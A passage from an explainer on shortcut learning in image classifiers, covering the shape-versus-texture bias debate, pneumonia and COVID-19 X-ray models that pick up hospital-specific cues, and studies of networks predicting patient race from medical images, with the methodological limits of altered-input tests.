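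$$J=\frac{\text{scatter between classes}}{\text{scatter within classes}},\qquad \text{damage}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

If $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. The researchers blurred images to reduce texture, warped them to disrupt shape, and compared accuracy at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

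This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion, but matching the damage may not be the only reason, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping. Even without matching, at a single setting of each treatment, four of the five networks did worse on blurred images. Blurring also weakens edges, which are part of shape. The result depends on how researchers remove each cue, as well as on the networks.

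The original conflict images have problems too. In some, one cue almost hides the other, as when elephant texture makes a keyboard unrecognisable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often disagreed about the textures. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet class, rather than just the 16 in the experiment, they named the shape in 4% of images on average and the texture in 21%.

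Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%, although it is far worse at using each cue. Their test reports the two abilities separately and uses clearer images of each cue. On these images, the networks recognised 46% of shapes and 63% of textures.

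The finding that older convolutional networks usually choose texture in Geirhos and colleagues' images still stands. It is unclear whether these networks rely more on texture than on shape in ordinary photographs, because researchers have not agreed on how to remove equal amounts of each.

### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

In medicine, the rival explanations for a model's accuracy are often that it recognises the disease and that it recognises where the image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays and tested them across three hospital systems, using 158,323 images in all. According to the review *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, their models predicted pneumonia by learning where an X-ray was taken.

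A model can predict pneumonia better than chance by recognising only which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of the patients at the first have pneumonia but only 1% at the second. The model can rank every patient at the first hospital above every patient at the second. About 97% of pneumonia patients come from the first hospital, and about 59% of the other patients come from the second, so the model's AUC is about 0.78 if ties count as half.

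Calculating the AUC within each hospital would expose this model, because it can't rank patients from the same hospital and would score 0.5. A model that recognises pneumonia would keep a good score within each hospital. This check requires no new images, only a record of which hospital each image came from. However, it would miss a shortcut that works inside a single hospital, such as recognising images from a portable scanner that staff use for the sickest patients.

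In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in models for detecting COVID-19. The models were highly accurate on X-rays from sources they had been trained on but performed poorly on X-rays from new sources. The researchers suggested that the networks could have used differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned.

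A model's accuracy can fall on new data even if it has not learned to recognise the hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on its first data set and 0.67 on a second. Both sets came from the same institution, but the second included patients from almost a year later. Changes in the patients, the disease or the equipment could explain such a drop, as could an unusually easy first test set. To attribute it to a hospital shortcut, researchers need evidence that the model responds to signs of the hospital.

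### Recognising race from X-rays

The hardest case so far concerns networks that can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category, not a biological one. The networks' AUCs on chest X-rays were 0.94 to 0.99. On images from other institutions, they were 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the data sets and the racial group. Networks could also predict race from mammograms, chest CT scans and X-rays of the hand and neck.

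The researchers then tested a long list of possible explanations, some of them by predicting race from a suspected factor alone.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses, in two data sets | 0.61 and 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Mammograms, for comparison | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays, for comparison | 0.94 to 0.99 |

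None of the recorded factors predicts nearly as well as the images do, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. This inference depends on how well the records measure those factors. Body mass index, for instance, is a crude summary of a person's build, and an X-ray contains much more detail about it.

Disease is also a little harder to rule out as the cue than it appears from the table. Networks could recognise race among patients with no diagnosed abnormality, which is evidence against disease as the cue. But a network trained on data with equal disease distributions had an AUC of only 0.75. This result doesn't show that disease was the cue, because balancing a data set usually means discarding images, and the smaller training set might explain the lower AUC.

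Next, Gichoya and colleagues looked for the part of the image that contained the information. After they clipped the brightest pixels, which include much of the bone, AUCs for Black patients were still 0.96 and 0.94 in two data sets. When they divided X-rays into a 3-by-3 grid, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks trained only on coarse structure did well, as did networks trained only on fine detail, even when the fine-detail images were so degraded that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

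These results are good evidence that information about race is spread throughout the images. They don't show which information a network uses when it has the whole X-ray, because training on one square produces a new network that has to use whatever that square contains.

### What later studies of race recognition found

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each chest X-ray to a count of the pixels at each shade of grey, which removed all the structure from the image. Their best model predicted race from these counts with an AUC of 0.77, and most others scored between 0.55 and 0.75. The mixture of shades therefore contains some information about race, but not enough to explain the results from full images.

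They also tested whether the equipment was responsible. On X-rays from a single make and model of scanner, taken at the same voltage and within a narrow range of exposures, a network given the full images still had an AUC of 0.99. Differences in those settings are therefore not necessary for recognising race, but a network may still use them when they are present. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings did influence such predictions in two widely used data sets.

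Gichoya and colleagues showed that a network can recognise race with the brightest pixels clipped, but a network may still use bone when it is visible. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to change one visual property of an X-ray at a time, then checked how a classifier's prediction changed. Making the bones more conspicuous raised the predicted probability that the patient was Black, while more lung volume in the upper chest or a higher collarbone lowered it.

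It is less clear why these properties are related to race. A panel of doctors, social scientists and engineers considered lung volume and collarbone position likely confounds. Collarbones tend to appear higher in X-rays taken at the bedside. The panel had expected more bedside X-rays among Black patients, which would make a high collarbone a sign of Black race, but the classifier made the opposite association. One possible reason is that White patients made up a larger share of the bedside images than of the standard ones in the training data. Lang and colleagues present such explanations as hypotheses for further study and warn that their method doesn't establish causes.

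*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and attributes race recognition largely to non-biological confounds. It uses a program that describes in words how two sets of images differ, and compares X-rays of White and Asian patients that a classifier had labelled with high confidence. This method is useful for finding candidate explanations, but the classifier may not use the differences it finds. To test whether the classifier uses a particular difference, researchers would have to change that property in the images and see whether the prediction changed.

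A network that can identify race may or may not use it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, reply that being able to identify race doesn't imply using it. They cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much information about race in single-disease diagnostic networks as in a network trained on ordinary photographs. Some differences in diagnostic performance between racial groups also tended to disappear once researchers accounted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

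Sutariya and Petersen processed chest X-rays in different ways and trained networks to diagnose diseases from them. They then trained a probe on each network to predict race. The table gives the results on X-rays from another institution.

| Processing | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average gap in disease AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Black out everything except the area around the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
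| Crop to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Adjust local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it reduced the information about race with little loss of diagnostic accuracy. Blacking out the surroundings removed more of that information, but the gap between racial groups stayed the same. Adjusting the contrast left the information in place, and the gap was slightly smaller. The differences are small, and on X-rays from the original institution cropping reduced neither the information about race nor the gap. The amount of decodable information about race is therefore a poor measure of whether a diagnosis depends on that information. A direct test would be to change the signs of race in an X-ray without changing the signs of disease, and check whether the diagnosis changes, but nobody has isolated the signs of race well enough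 to do this.

### Problems with altered inputs

An altered image may lower a network's accuracy because it is unlike anything in the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, the networks did much worse than people, which could mean that the networks depended on texture or that they had never seen a drawing. Partly for this reason, the researchers used style transfer, which keeps the images closer to natural photographs. The repainted images are still strange enough to make the 16.4% hard to interpret.

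Retraining a network on altered images makes such images familiar to it, but it also produces a different network, which may learn to use the alteration itself. For example, blacking out everything except the lungs leaves an edge that traces their outline. Sutariya and Petersen tried cropping partly to avoid such an artificial boundary. Lang and colleagues' generator makes more natural changes, but it can produce unrealistic images if the change is too large, and it works best on standardised pictures such as X-rays. Their experts also couldn't always say what had changed.

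Features that overlap in an image are difficult to change separately. The cues in the two-cue example are separate numbers, but in an X-ray the bones, heart and lungs overlap, so clipping bright pixels affects more than bone and may leave some bone behind. Texture and shape are also hard to separate. Geirhos and colleagues' "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" could be using either the repeating pattern or the outline of a single bottle.

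Even with perfect control over the inputs, researchers could not distinguish two programs that always give the same answers, or test an explanation that nobody has thought of. Suppose cue 1 is a shadow on an X-ray, and every image with the shadow also has slightly lower contrast. A researcher collects images in which the shadow and cue 2 indicate different diagnoses, and the model gives the diagnosis indicated by the shadow every time. A model that used only the contrast would give the same answers. The V1 experiments also left an alternative explanation untested until researchers thought to change the frame around the stripes.

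In the race experiments, researchers could at least see that something was missing, because no recorded factor came close to explaining an AUC above 0.9. Usually there is no such sign. If researchers test two accounts and one predicts every answer correctly, they have no reason from those answers alone to suspect that a third account would have done just as well.
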